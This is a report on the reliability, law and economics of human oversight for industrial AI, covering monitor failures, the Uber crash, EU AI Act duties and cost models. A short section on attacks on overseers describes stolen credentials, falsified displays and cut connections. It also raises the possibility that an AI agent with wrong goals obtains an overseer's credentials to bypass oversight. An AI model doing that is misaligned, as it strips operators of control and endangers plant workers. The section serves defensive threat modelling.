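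Real values of β may be higher than engineers have assumed. Hauge, Hoem and colleagues (2015), in *Common Cause Failures in Safety Instrumented Systems*, reviewed about 12,000 maintenance notifications from six oil and gas installations. They suggest values of 11 to 20 per cent for different kinds of equipment, compared with 5 to 7 per cent in a 2013 industry handbook. For instruments that measure pressure, level, temperature and flow, they raised β from 6 to 15 per cent. At the higher value, two such instruments that each fail 1 per cent of the time would fail together 0.16 per cent of the time instead of 0.07 per cent.

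Sites also differ widely from the average. Hauge and colleagues found no common-cause failures in some types of equipment at some installations, and an excessive share at others. A plant should therefore check its own maintenance records before using a general figure.

### An AI and a monitor with the same sensors

The figures from oil and gas installations describe groups of similar components, such as valves. An AI and its monitor are different programs, but they can still fail from the same cause. In the earlier water tank example, a stuck level gauge would mislead both, so β for this fault is effectively 100 per cent, however carefully engineers have checked the monitor's code.

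Shared training data can have the same effect. If the AI and a learned monitor were both trained on data that included no cold starts with a worn valve, both may classify the readings as normal. Suppose 30 per cent of an AI's dangerous errors come from bad sensor readings, 20 per cent from conditions missing from its training data and 50 per cent from other causes. Suppose also that the monitor catches 95 per cent of the errors whose causes do not affect it too, and none of the others.

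| Monitor | Share of dangerous errors caught |
|---|---|
| Same sensors and training data as the AI | 48% |
| Own sensors, same training data | 76% |
| Own sensors, and limits based on physics | 95% |

The same monitor could be rated as failing 1 time in 20 or about half the time. Engineers would not discover the difference by injecting errors into the AI's commands, because the sensors would be working during the test. They also have to test the system with false sensor readings and unfamiliar conditions.

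Separate sensors add work on top of the cost of the instruments. Both sets need calibrating, preferably by different technicians on different days with different reference gauges, so that a single error doesn't affect both. When the two sets disagree, the operator has to work out which is right.

### Perrow, Sagan and the reply

The beta factor covers safeguards that fail together. Safeguards can also interact in ways nobody expected, a problem the sociologist Charles Perrow described in *Normal Accidents* (1984). He argued that serious accidents are inevitable in systems that are both complex and tightly coupled, meaning that one event follows another too quickly for people to step in. Small failures in these systems combine in ways operators can't understand in time. Safety devices can make this worse because they add parts that can interact.

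One of Perrow's examples is the Fermi 1 reactor near Detroit. Its designers added zirconium plates at the bottom of the vessel as a safety measure. In 1966 a piece came loose and blocked the flow of coolant, and some of the fuel melted.

Oversight software could cause a smaller version of this problem. Suppose a monitor loses its data feed and hands a pump to the fallback controller. The flow changes, a drift test raises an alert about the new readings, and a maintenance model predicts a fault. The operator now has three warnings about a healthy pump and has to trace them all to a broken network connection. CISA and its partners also say that using AI in OT could couple systems more tightly, raising the risk that one failure leads to others.

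Perrow also thought that such systems place contradictory demands on an organisation. Their complexity requires people on the spot who can improvise, but their tight coupling leaves no time to improvise and so requires strict central rules. He doubted that an organisation could meet both demands.

The political scientist Scott Sagan tested these ideas on the US nuclear arsenal in *The Limits of Safety* (1993). In one of his cases, from 1968, a bomber circled near the Thule air base in Greenland to watch the base's missile-warning radar, so that commanders who lost contact with the radar could tell an attack from a technical fault. The bomber, which carried four hydrogen bombs, caught fire and crashed a few miles from the base. There was no nuclear explosion, but if there had been, commanders could have mistaken it for an attack, the kind of error the bomber was there to prevent.

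In a 2004 article on guards at nuclear sites, Sagan gave three reasons why adding backups can make a system less safe. First, the backups can share a cause of failure or introduce a new one, such as an extra guard who steals. Second, people may do less because they expect somebody else to act, as Gaube and colleagues feared with two overseers of a hiring AI. Third, managers may use the extra protection as a reason to take more risk. A plant that adds a monitor and then runs its vessel closer to the pressure limit may increase its output without becoming any safer.

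Researchers at Berkeley, including Todd La Porte, Gene Rochlin and Karlene Roberts, reached more hopeful conclusions. They studied organisations that ran complex, dangerous technology with few accidents, such as aircraft carriers, air traffic control and a nuclear power plant. On the carriers, officers normally gave the orders, but even a junior sailor could stop a landing that looked unsafe. Crews trained constantly, checked each other's work and reported their own mistakes. This is evidence against Perrow's claim that organisations can't combine central rules with local judgement.

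Critics reply that the Berkeley group chose organisations with good records, and that a good record may partly be luck. Sagan found many near misses in the nuclear arsenal, whose record had seemed excellent. The navy can also afford more people and training than a small manufacturer.

The safety record of airlines is harder to dismiss, because it covers billions of passengers. Barnett and Reig Torra, in *Airline Safety: Still Getting Better?* (2024), estimate that the risk of death fell from 1 in 350,000 boardings in 1968 to 1977 to 1 in 13.7 million in 2018 to 2022. Aircraft gained many layers of automation and warnings over that time. The figures show that a complex system can gain layers and become much safer, but they don't show how much each layer contributed, because engines, training and accident investigation also improved.

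Perrow's argument is therefore a good reason to check what each oversight layer connects to, though not to reject such layers in general. A mechanical relief valve that works by itself adds little for operators to understand, while a monitor that shares a network with five other programs and can switch controllers adds much more. Neither side of the debate offers a formula for when another layer starts to do harm.

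### Needless shutdowns

Some of the risk a layer adds can be calculated. A monitor that can stop a plant will sometimes stop it when nothing is wrong, and CISA and its partners warn that false alarms from AI could cause unnecessary downtime or even safety incidents.

Engineers can trade missed faults against needless shutdowns by choosing how many monitors must agree before the plant shuts down. The next table assumes that each monitor misses 1 per cent of real faults and would by itself cause one needless shutdown in ten years. It also assumes that 10 per cent of each kind of error comes from causes the monitors share, and that technicians promptly repair any monitor that breaks.

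| Arrangement | Real faults missed | Needless shutdowns |
|---|---|---|
| One monitor | 1% | 1 in 10 years |
| Two, and either can stop the plant | 0.11% | 1 in 5 years |
| Two, and both must agree | 1.9% | 1 in 100 years |
| Three, and any two must agree | 0.12% | About 1 in 100 years |

A company with two monitors has to choose which kind of error to reduce, but with three it can reduce both. A third monitor can therefore be worth buying even though it hardly lowers the chance that all the monitors fail together.

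A needless shutdown loses production, and the restart can be dangerous. Operators have to take the plant through temperatures and pressures it rarely reaches, often with some alarms disabled and several steps done manually. In March 2005, an explosion during the start-up of a unit at BP's Texas City refinery killed 15 people and injured 180. The unit had been shut down for maintenance, not because of a false alarm. The US Chemical Safety Board found that some operators had worked 12-hour shifts for 29 or more days in a row. Bridges and Clark warn that long hours in the two weeks before a restart can make errors 10 or 20 times more likely.

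The risk of restarting can cancel out a monitor's benefit. Suppose a plant would have one serious accident per 1,000 years without a monitor, and the monitor prevents 90 per cent of them. It also causes one needless shutdown a year, and each restart has a 1 in 2,000 chance of an equally serious accident:

0.001 × 0.1 + 1 × 0.0005 = 0.0006 accidents a year

The monitor then cuts the risk by 40 per cent instead of 90. If it caused two needless shutdowns a year, the plant would be slightly more dangerous than without the monitor. The 1 in 2,000 is an assumption, and the real figure will differ greatly between a chemical reactor and a conveyor belt. But a company that knows only its monitor's catch rate can't tell whether the monitor makes the plant safer.

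Switching to a fallback controller, as in the Simplex design, avoids many restarts because the plant keeps running. A false alert then lowers efficiency somewhat for a few hours. Where a full stop is the only safe response, reducing false alerts improves safety as well as saving money.

### Attacks on the overseers

The calculations so far assume that failures happen by chance, but an attacker can choose which layers to disable and can disable them together. Ditz, Lazar and colleagues (2025), in *Secure Human Oversight of AI*, argue that human oversight gives attackers new targets. Five of the paper's seven authors work at Germany's Federal Office for Information Security, which co-wrote the guidance on AI in OT.

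The paper treats an oversight arrangement like a computer application and applies threat modelling, a standard security method. The analyst maps how information flows between the AI, its users, the overseers, their software and their managers, then looks for places where someone could impersonate another person, alter data, hide actions, read secrets, block access or gain extra powers.

Overseers are attractive targets because they have far-reaching access to the AI. Somebody who steals an overseer's password can give the AI instructions that the system records as the overseer's own. An attacker could also falsify what the overseer sees, or cut the connection so that the overseer can't intervene. Without touching the software, an attacker could also bribe or threaten the overseer. Ditz and colleagues add that an AI agent pursuing the wrong goals might itself obtain an overseer's credentials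 and bypass oversight.

The countermeasures are mostly familiar: encryption, intrusion detection, better records of what the software contains, training against manipulation, and hiring people to simulate attacks. Ditz and colleagues call their list a minimum. Because they analysed a general diagram rather than a working plant, they can't say how often such attacks happen or how much each countermeasure helps.

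Most of the exposure to attack comes from the ability to intervene remotely. A dashboard can use data that flows only out of the plant, as CISA and its partners recommend, so an attacker who breaks into the dashboard has no direct route back into the plant. A remote override, however, needs a connection into the plant. A stop button wired directly to the machine avoids this risk, but works only if someone is near it. A company that wants one expert to supervise ten sites therefore has to accept the connection and pay to protect it.

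### The Uber crash

On the night of 18 March 2018, an Uber test vehicle under computer control hit and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) describes the vehicle's safeguards in unusual detail. Uber had weakened three of them, each for a practical reason.

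The system detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact, but Uber had not designed it to account for pedestrians away from a crosswalk. It classified her at different times as a vehicle, a bicycle and an unknown object. Each time the classification changed, the system discarded its record of her earlier movement, so it never predicted that she would cross in front of the car. It detected an emergency only 1.2 seconds before the impact.

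**Suppressed braking.** Uber had programmed the system to wait one second in an emergency before braking hard, which gave the software time to check the hazard and the operator time to take over. But the system did not alert the operator when that second began. Uber told investigators it worried that false alarms would cause extreme manoeuvres. This was reasonable, since a car that brakes hard for no reason may be hit from behind. Other vehicles had run into the back of Uber's test vehicles 25 times in the previous 18 months, although the NTSB does not say whether needless braking caused any of these crashes.

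After that second, the system still did not brake hard, because Uber allowed hard braking only if it would prevent a crash, not if it would just make one less severe. The system sounded an alert and began to plan a gradual slowdown with 0.2 seconds left before impact. The car hit Herzberg at 39 mph.

A rough calculation from the NTSB's figures suggests that even without the delay, braking would have cut the impact speed only to between 30 and 35 mph, because Uber also limited how quickly the braking could build up. With the looser limit that Uber adopted later, the speed would have been between 20 and 25 mph. The system had to recognise the danger earlier to avoid the crash.

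Uber's car was a Volvo with its own collision warning and automatic emergency braking, which switched off whenever Uber's system was driving. The two systems' radars used the same frequencies and could interfere with each other, and the brakes had no rule for which system's commands took priority if both gave them. Uber avoided having to solve these problems by switching off Volvo's system, but this removed a layer that could detect pedestrians independently of Uber's software.

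Volvo later simulated the crash with 20 variations in how Herzberg moved. Its system avoided her in 17 and hit her at less than 10 mph in the other three. The simulation assumed perfect sensors, and the real car was travelling at about the top speed at which the system was designed to respond to pedestrians. But when Thatcham Research, a British testing organisation, recreated the crash on a closed course with a dummy, the standard Volvo either avoided the dummy or slowed considerably.

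Until autumn 2017, Uber's test vehicles carried two people, one ready to drive and one recording unusual events on a laptop. Uber then fitted a tablet that made recording easier and gave both jobs to the driver. The company said this let it put more test vehicles on the road. With the same number of staff, it could in principle run twice as many. Other companies, such as GM's Cruise, used two people, according to Fortune (2019).

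The remaining operator was streaming a television show on a phone. She looked down about a third of the time the car was moving, including most of the last six seconds. The NTSB calculated that an attentive operator would have had two to four seconds to react and would probably have avoided the crash or made it less severe. It named her failure to watch the road as the probable cause and listed Uber's poor risk assessment and supervision among the contributing factors. Cameras in the cars recorded the operators, but supervisors rarely watched the videos.

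A second operator might not have saved Herzberg, because that person's main job was to look at a laptop. But the driver would have found it harder to watch television with a colleague in the next seat, and the NTSB regards the second operator as both an extra observer and a reminder of the driver's duties.

| Uber's choice | What it saved | What it removed |
|---|---|---|
| Wait one second, and brake hard only to prevent a crash | Needless hard braking | Most of the time left to slow down |
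| Switch off Volvo's braking | Work on radar frequencies and brake priorities | A separate system that could detect pedestrians |
| Use one operator | Half the operators' hours for each vehicle | A second observer, and some of the driver's attention |

These choices left the operator as the only safeguard that could prevent the crash. The usual LOPA figure for a trained operator responding to an alarm is 1 failure in 10. Uber's operator had no alarm until it was too late, and had to keep watching a system that rarely needed intervention.

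Uber reversed all three choices before it resumed testing on public roads in December 2018. It changed its radar frequency and worked with Volvo on rules for which system controls the brakes. It put a second person back in the car and added a camera system that chimes when the driver looks away for several seconds. It also removed the one-second wait and reported no increase in false alarms. But it was now testing on a one-mile loop at no more than 25 mph, so that result does not show how many false alarms the wait had prevented at 45 mph.

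## What does the law require, and what has compliance been estimated to cost?

Uber decided for itself how many operators to put in a car and when the software could brake. The European Union's AI Act, a 2024 law, will give companies less freedom with some industrial AI by requiring human oversight of "high-risk" systems. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), usually called the Digital Omnibus on AI, amended the Act in July 2026, delaying this requirement and changing which industrial systems it covers.

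### What makers and users must do

The Act divides duties between the provider, which develops an AI system, and the deployer, which uses it. A company that builds an AI system for its own plant is both provider and deployer. The Omnibus did not amend the two main articles on oversight, Articles 14 and 26.

Article 14 requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively during use, as the European Commission's *Article 14* summarises it. The overseer must be able to understand the system's abilities and limits, notice anomalies, interpret the outputs, override them and bring the system to a safe stop. The provider can build these measures in or specify them for the deployer to carry out. They must be proportionate to the risk, the AI's autonomy and the setting.

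Under Article 26, deployers must follow the provider's instructions and assign oversight to people with the competence, training and authority for it. They must also monitor the system, suspend its use if it becomes dangerous, report serious incidents and keep its logs for at least six months. Employers must tell workers before using a high-risk system in the workplace. Fines for breaking these rules can reach €15 million or 3 per cent of worldwide turnover.

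For industrial systems, neither article specifies how many overseers are needed, how quickly they must respond or what minimum share of errors they must catch. A utility could assign one engineer to a single AI system or to forty, but would have to justify either choice based on the risk.

Article 14 requires providers to enable overseers to stay aware of automation bias. Laux and Ruschemeier's *Automation bias in the AI Act* (2025) argues that this focus on providers does not adequately address design and context as causes of the bias. An operator who knows about automation bias may still accept a wrong recommendation because there are 20 more to review before the shift ends.

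A deployer can also become a provider by accident. Suppose a utility buys a model that advises on turbine maintenance, then connects it to a switch that trips the turbine. If the new purpose makes the system high-risk, the utility takes on the provider's duties. Under the Omnibus, the original vendor must then supply documentation, information about known failure modes and access for testing, unless it had clearly specified that its product must not be turned into a high-risk system. Cautious vendors will probably put that restriction in their manuals, so a utility should agree with the vendor on this support before it buys.

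### Which industrial systems count

Jones Day's *Draft EU Guidelines Clarify When AI Systems Are High-Risk* (2026) describes two ways an AI system can be classed as high-risk. First, it can be a product, or a safety component of a product, that falls under certain EU product laws, such as those on lifts and pressure equipment, and needs a third-party assessment. Second, it can have a use on the Act's list of sensitive uses, unless it poses no significant risk. For infrastructure, according to the law firm Addleshaw Goddard, the list covers safety components in critical digital infrastructure, road traffic, and the supply of water, gas, heating or electricity.

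Refineries, chemical plants and factories are not on that list. The AI Act's oversight duties would apply to an AI at a refinery like Milford Haven only if it were part of a product, such as a pressure vessel whose safety system uses it. Other EU law covers major accidents at such sites, but the Act's oversight duties would not apply to much of the equipment where an AI error could do the most damage.

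Both routes depend on the term "safety component". Before the Omnibus, this meant a component that fulfils a safety function, or one whose failure endangers people or property. The European Union kept both parts of the definition but limited the first to components intended to prevent or reduce risks to health and safety. It also excluded AI used solely for the non-safety aspects of areas such as performance optimisation, convenience and quality control. However, an AI whose failure would endanger health and safety still counts as a safety component, whatever its purpose. The new definition therefore mainly removes systems that posed little danger.

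The Omnibus made a larger change for machinery by moving the Machinery Regulation to a list of laws that govern their own products. Articles 14 and 26 will therefore not apply directly to AI safety components in machines. Instead, the Commission must add requirements to the Machinery Regulation, to apply by 2 August 2028. These must reflect the AI Act's design requirements, including human oversight, and its rules on quality management, logs, monitoring after sale and incident reports. The Commission does not have to carry over Article 26, so a factory may have no AI-specific duty to appoint a trained overseer for such a machine, although ordinary workplace safety law still applies.

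The duties for the listed uses now start on 2 December 2027 instead of 2 August 2026, and those for products on 2 August 2028, a year later than planned. The European Union says it moved the dates because technical standards and national authorities were not ready in time. A system that enters service before its deadline is exempt until its design changes significantly, and the maker can keep supplying identical units. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case.

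The exemption gives companies a reason to install an AI early and then avoid changing its design. This is a bad incentive where a model needs retraining whenever the plant changes, and it is unclear how much retraining a company could do before losing the exemption.

### Three systems tested

| System | Safety component? | Oversight rules | Start |
|---|---|---|---|
| Optimiser that saves energy in an office's cooling | No, unless its failure could hurt someone | None for high-risk AI | – |
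| Camera that stops a press when a hand comes near | Yes | Machinery Regulation, once amended | By 2 August 2028 |
| Controller that disconnects overloaded power lines | Yes | AI Act, Articles 14 and 26 | 2 December 2027 |

**The energy optimiser** is the easiest case as long as the worst it can do is overheat an office. Its owner must still support staff in learning about AI, as every deployer must, though the Omnibus has softened this duty. If the optimiser instead adjusts the burners of a boiler that heats a whole district, an error could let unburnt gas build up, so the exception for dangerous failures may bring the optimiser back into the high-risk category.

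The company might reply that a separate flame detector would cut off the gas. The definition doesn't specify whether regulators should assume that detector is working when they judge the effects of the AI's failure. If they ignore other safeguards, almost any AI that controls dangerous equipment in a listed sector is a safety component. If they take safeguards into account, a company could keep its AI out of the category by installing an independent safeguard, so the rule would reward companies for adding the kind of protection that reduces risk most.

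**The guarding camera** has a safety function because it exists to prevent injuries, but it is high-risk only if the law also requires a third-party assessment. The Machinery Regulation, which applies from January 2027, requires one for safety components with self-evolving behaviour based on machine learning. Lawyers could argue over whether this covers a model that its maker trains once and freezes. A camera that counts parts would be exempt unless it also stopped the press. A hand can reach the press in a fraction of a second, so nobody can supervise each of the camera's decisions. Oversight has to mean regular tests, a warning when the lens is dirty and an ordinary stop button.

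**The grid controller** is a safety component if it disconnects lines to prevent fires or damage. A controller that balances supply and demand is harder to classify. The recitals of the 2024 Act describe safety components of infrastructure as protective systems that the infrastructure can function without, and a grid needs balancing to function. But the controller's failure could black out a city and endanger people who depend on medical equipment, which fits the second half of the definition. An operator would be wise to treat the controller as high-risk until a regulator or court decides. Its maker can normally assess it without an outside body.

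The European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification on high-risk AI general principles* (2026) may help with such cases. The Commission published them on 19 May 2026, before the EU adopted the new definition (Ahmadi and Haas, 2026). The guidelines state that they are not binding and that only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively.

### The €7,764 estimate

The best-known estimate of compliance costs predates the Act. In *Study to Support an Impact Assessment of Regulatory Requirements for Artificial Intelligence*, written for the European Commission, Renda, Arroyo and colleagues (2021) estimated the cost of five requirements. They listed the tasks each requirement would create, took standard times for such tasks from a German government method, and multiplied the hours by an hourly wage of €32. They then added the cost of extra staff and purchases.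 The table gives the annual cost for one AI system.

| Requirement | Labour for listed tasks | Extra staff | Purchases | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training data | €2,763 | – | – | €2,763 |
| Documents and records | €1,190 | €3,200 | – | €4,390 |
| Information for users | €3,627 | – | – | €3,627 |
| Human oversight | €864 | €6,400 | €500 | €7,764 |
| Robustness and accuracy | €2,533 | €3,200 | €5,000 | €10,733 |
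| All five | €10,977 | €12,800 | €5,500 | €29,277 |

The €864 for human oversight pays for 27 hours of work: ten on hiring, nine on software upgrades and eight on what Renda and colleagues call "extensive staff training". The €6,400 pays for a tenth of an experienced data scientist's time, which is less than four hours a week. The €500 is for software, such as a tool that detects anomalies.

Renda and colleagues acknowledged how uncertain this is, writing that human oversight does not easily fit the standard tables because its scope and form vary so much. They did not know how many existing systems had too little oversight, what kind of oversight regulators would accept, or whether companies would have to redesign their AI. The Act did not yet exist, so they worked from the five requirements in a 2020 policy paper. People from industry and product certification bodies regarded the estimates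 as notional.

The most disputed assumption was the wage of €32 an hour, the EU average for the information and communication sector. Most experts at a workshop found it too low for AI specialists. Renda and colleagues replied that these experts worked in richer economies and that an EU-wide study should use the EU average. That is reasonable for a total across Europe, but a company estimating its own costs should use its own wages. At €64 an hour for all staff, human oversight would cost €15,028 and the five requirements €53,054.

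The study's headline figure of 17 per cent is an annual cost, €29,277, as a share of a one-off price, the €170,000 value of a reference system. The study based that value on prices of $100,000 to $300,000 on three commercial websites. If a company used the system for five years and the full cost recurred each year, compliance would come to about €146,000, or 86 per cent of the price. The real figure should be lower, because some tasks, such as reading the rules for the first time, would not recur.

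The method also assumes that compliance costs rise in proportion to the system's price. Human oversight would cost €776 a year for a €17,000 system and €77,640 for a €1.7 million system. But a cheap camera that guards a press may need far more careful oversight than an expensive model that schedules deliveries. The proportional rule may work well enough for adding up costs across Europe, but it is a poor way to estimate them for a single plant.

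### What the estimate leaves out

For a plant whose AI needs somebody available day and night, the study's largest omission is continuous staffing. At €32 an hour, one round-the-clock post costs about €280,000 a year, 36 times the study's estimate for human oversight. Alerts that can wait may also take more time to review than the study's estimate. In the earlier example of 500 machines, reviewing alerts took about 1,000 hours a year, compared with roughly 220 in the study.

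The estimate also omits the savings lost when engineers limit the AI, the cost of needless shutdowns, the cost of practice to maintain manual skills, and legal advice. Renda and colleagues found legal fees of €250 to €1,600 an hour but could not tell how many hours a company would need. At the top rate, five hours would cost more than the €7,764.

Other omissions make the estimate too high. The €29,277 figure is for a company that does none of the required work already. After allowing for work that companies already do, Renda and colleagues reduced it to an economy-wide average of €18,629 in 2025, or 11 per cent of the reference price.

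The study measured how prepared each sector was by how intensively it used data, and assumed that preparation could save at most half the cost. On this measure, hotels and restaurants scored nearly twice as high as manufacturing in 2020. But the measure leaves out a factory's interlocks, alarm reviews and change procedures, which are closer to what Article 14 requires than a hotel's booking records are. A well-run plant may therefore have less to add than the study implies.

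### The dispute over €31 billion and €400,000

Mueller, who worked for the think tank Center for Data Innovation, used the study in *AI Act Would Cost the EU Economy €31 Billion Over 5 Years* to argue that the proposed law would badly damage European business. The €31 billion covered all AI in Europe, and a small or medium-sized company using a high-risk system would supposedly pay up to €400,000.

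CEPS, the research institute that led the study, objected in *Clarifying the costs for the EU's AI Act* (2021) that the main duties covered only high-risk systems, which the study had assumed to be 10 per cent of the total, and that the 17 per cent applied only to companies with no relevant practice in place. CEPS was right. The study's high-growth projections for 2021 to 2025 add up to €31 billion for all AI, but only €2.4 billion for high-risk systems after allowing for existing practice. The lower figure depends on the assumed 10 per cent, and the Commission expected anything from 5 to 15 per cent.

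The €400,000 was for a quality management system, the documented procedures a provider uses to control how it designs, tests and monitors its products. CEPS replied that the study's figures were "actually different", at €193,000 to €330,000 to set up a system and €71,400 a year to maintain it. It suggested that Mueller had probably added the two. The study also adds them, giving a range of €264,400 to €401,450 for a company with 100 employees and no existing system. That range covers the set-up, the first year's upkeep and the assessment of one product. Mueller therefore quoted the study's upper figure fairly on this point.

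Mueller was wrong to apply this cost to a typical company that uses AI, because only providers need a quality management system. A manufacturer that buys its AI would not pay it directly, though the vendor might pass some of it on. Many industrial suppliers already have such a system and would pay less. The study estimates their one-off costs at €117,750 to €174,800, including one product. It adds the same €71,400 a year, although it describes most of that work as normal practice for such companies.

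All these figures for quality management depend heavily on one health software expert at Philips, whom the researchers interviewed twice. Six of the 11 people who answered a survey at the workshop considered the expert's estimates the most realistic. Medical software is a sensible comparison because it is also heavily regulated, but a maker of pump monitors may work quite differently.

There seems to be no estimate from 2025 or 2026 that uses companies' own records of what human oversight costs them. The European Union wrote in the Omnibus that the compliance burden had turned out heavier than expected, but gave no sum. The 2021 study assumed that companies would begin paying in 2022, but the duties do not start until December 2027, so the first figures from real compliance may not appear before 2028.

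### Safety standards for AI

Engineers already have standards for functional safety, which cover control systems that safety depends on, such as a sensor and valve that shut off gas. The main one, IEC 61508, grades safety functions by how rarely they fail. At level 1, a function that operates only on demand fails between 1 in 10 and 1 in 100 times, and at level 2 between 1 in 100 and 1 in 1,000. The 2010 edition advises against using AI to correct faults in safety software at level 2 and above.

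ISO/IEC TR 5469, a technical report from 2024, looks at AI more broadly. It covers AI inside a safety function, conventional safety functions that protect equipment controlled by an AI, and AI that helps engineers develop safety functions. It sorts AI technology into three classes:

- **Class I:** engineers can develop and review the AI under existing safety standards.
- **Class II:** existing standards are not enough, but engineers can identify the properties the AI needs and methods to achieve them.
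- **Class III:** no such set of methods is known.

A short points system like those Rudin recommends might fall into Class I, while a large neural network is more likely to be in Class II or III. The report also grades how the AI is used, from making decisions inside a safety function to being isolated so that it cannot affect safety. A company can therefore save a lot of work by keeping the AI outside the safety function and putting a conventional safeguard around it, as in the Simplex design.

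A technical report offers information rather than requirements, so a company cannot certify its product against it. ISO and IEC have been developing the TS 22440 series to add requirements, with separate parts for guidance and worked examples. Following such a document would help an engineer defend a design, but only European standards that the EU has formally recognised can create a legal presumption that the design meets the AI Act. Under the Omnibus, makers of AI safety components for machines can rely on the AI Act's recognised standards until the Machinery Regulation has its own.

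### The United States

The Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), the federal regulator of workplace safety, has no rule specific to AI, but employers must still meet its general rules. For example, OSHA's rule on mechanical power presses allows employers to use a sensing device that stops the press when a hand is in danger. A fault in the device must not prevent the press from stopping, and must block the next stroke until somebody repairs the device. A company that replaces a light curtain with an AI camera would have to show that the camera meets the same conditions, which is hard if the fault is the model's failure to recognise a hand.

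At sites with large amounts of dangerous chemicals, OSHA's process-safety rule requires employers to analyse hazards, review changes to technology before making them, and give operators refresher training at least every three years. Replacing a conventional controller with an AI would ordinarily count as such a change. The review must consider the effects on safety and health, but OSHA does not specify how many people should watch the AI or what they should be able to see.

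Where no specific rule applies, OSHA can use the general duty clause of a 1970 law, which requires employers to keep workplaces free from recognised hazards that are likely to cause death or serious physical harm. To prove a violation, OSHA must show that the employer or its industry recognised the hazard and that there was a feasible way to reduce it. OSHA can use industry standards and guidance as evidence, so the voluntary guidance from CISA and its partners might matter in a case about an AI accident.

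In 2025, OSHA could fine a company at most $16,550 for a serious violation and $165,514 for a wilful or repeated one, far less than the AI Act allows. An American company's financial reasons for oversight are therefore more likely to be lost production, insurance and lawsuits than OSHA's fines.

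## How can a company decide how much oversight to pay for?

Neither the AI Act nor OSHA specifies how much human review an industrial AI needs, so a company has to work that out for itself. Where errors mainly cost money, it can start by comparing the losses that reviewers prevent with the costs of review.

### Reviewing everything

Suppose an AI produces N outputs a year, such as inspection decisions, and a person reviews each one before it takes effect. A share p of the outputs contains a harmful error. The reviewer catches a share c of those errors, and each catch avoids a loss of L, so reviewing an output prevents an average loss of pcL.

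The reviewer also wrongly overrules a share f of the correct outputs, at a cost of M each time. In a factory, M might be the value of a good part that someone scraps, and L the damage when a defective part goes through. *Trustworthy Visual Quality Inspection under Data Scarcity in Manufacturing* (2026) describes the same two kinds of error. Each review takes t hours at an hourly wage w. Software, training and other costs that do not depend on the number of outputs come to F a year. The yearly net benefit of review is then:

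N[pcL − (1 − p)fM − tw] − F

The next table uses invented figures. The AI produces 20,000 outputs a year, and 40 of them (0.2 per cent) contain a harmful error. Reviewers spend six minutes on each output and catch 60 per cent of the errors.

| Item | Calculation | Yearly amount |
|---|---|---|
| Losses prevented | 20,000 × 0.002 × 0.6 × €10,000 | €240,000 |
| Correct outputs overruled | 20,000 × 0.998 × 0.01 × €200 | −€39,920 |
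| Reviewers' time | 20,000 × 0.1 × €60 | −€120,000 |
| Fixed costs | | −€50,000 |
| Net benefit | | €30,080 |

The company gains about €30,000 a year if its estimates are accurate. If reviewers catch 40 per cent of the errors instead of 60, it loses about €50,000 a year. It breaks even if they catch about 52 per cent. It also breaks even if they catch 60 per cent but the average loss per error is €8,750 instead of €10,000.

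Catch rates varied widely in the experiments described earlier, so the company should measure its own by planting errors. If the true rate is 60 per cent, it would need about 160 planted errors to be reasonably sure that the rate is above 52 per cent, which is four times as many errors as the AI makes in a year. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026), which is about software, gives a simpler warning sign: an operator who never overrides a machine known to make errors is not reviewing its output.

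The formula also holds only if the company pays just for the minutes spent reviewing. Staffing a review post around the clock would cost about €525,000 a year at €60 an hour. All 40 errors together cost €400,000, so the post would lose money even if reviewers caught every one.

### Choosing which outputs to review

A company can usually do better by reviewing only some of the outputs. Suppose it can estimate the chance p that one particular output is wrong. Reviewing that output is worthwhile if the expected saving is greater than the cost:

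pcL > (1 − p)fM + tw

Collecting the terms that contain p gives the rule:

p > (tw + fM) / (cL + fM)

In the example, this is (6 + 2) / (6,000 + 2), or 0.13 per cent. A person should therefore review an output if it has more than about a 1 in 750 chance of being wrong. The calculation leaves out the fixed cost F because one more review does not change it, though the company still has to recover F from all the reviews together.

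Chow (1957) studied machines that recognise printed characters, and gave different weights to errors, correct readings and rejections, in which the machine declines to decide. *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff* (1970) developed this into what engineers now call Chow's rule. If an error costs 1 and a rejection costs d, the machine should reject whenever its chance of being wrong is greater than d. In an example from *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020), a rejection costs 0.2, so the machine decides for itself only if it is more than 80 per cent sure.

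If the reviewer catches every error and never overrules a correct output, the company's rule becomes Chow's, and the threshold is tw/L, or 0.06 per cent in the example. The actual threshold in the example is more than twice as high because the reviewer misses some errors and adds others, so fewer outputs are worth reviewing.

The threshold also depends on what the output is used for. If an error costs €1,000, review is worthwhile when the chance of error is above 1.3 per cent. If an error costs €100,000, review is worthwhile above 0.013 per cent. *Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition* (2026) derives a similar rule for fields in financial documents, and concludes that no single confidence threshold is generally best when fields differ in the consequences of errors, review costs and reviewers.

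A model's two possible answers can also need different thresholds for review. Yu, Liu and Zhang (2026), in *Cost-Aware Post-Hoc Deferral Under Calibration and Shift*, studied a model that predicts whether the Columbia River will be too warm for salmon. They assumed that missing a warm day costs 100 times as much as a review, and that a false alarm costs three times as much as a review. If the reviewer is always right, a "safe" prediction should be reviewed when its chance of being wrong is above 1 per cent, but a "too warm" prediction only when that chance is above 33 per cent. A plant could similarly set a much lower threshold for reviewing predictions that a generator is healthy than for predictions that it is faulty.

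### The least certain tenth

Many models give a confidence score with each output. Suppose the least confident 10 per cent of the company's outputs contain 70 per cent of its errors. Reviewing only those 2,000 outputs catches about 17 errors instead of 24, but takes 200 hours instead of 2,000. The net benefit rises from €30,000 to about €102,000.

Catching the seven extra errors through full review would prevent losses of €72,000 but cost the company €144,000. Reviewing the other 18,000 outputs would cost €108,000, and wrongly overruling some of them would cost another €36,000.

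The assumption that a tenth of the outputs contains 70 per cent of the errors is optimistic. In *Epistemic Uncertainty-Aware Defect Detection for Quality Control in Medical Device Manufacturing*, Butt, Romanelli and de Guzman (2026) trained models to decline their most uncertain cases. When a model sorted 266,170 medical device reports by severity, declining a tenth of them raised accuracy on the rest from 94.7 to 97.2 per cent, which implies that the declined tenth contained roughly 53 per cent of the errors. The declined tenth contained about 66 per cent of the errors on simulated data about soldering faults, but only about 27 per cent on a harder version of the same data.

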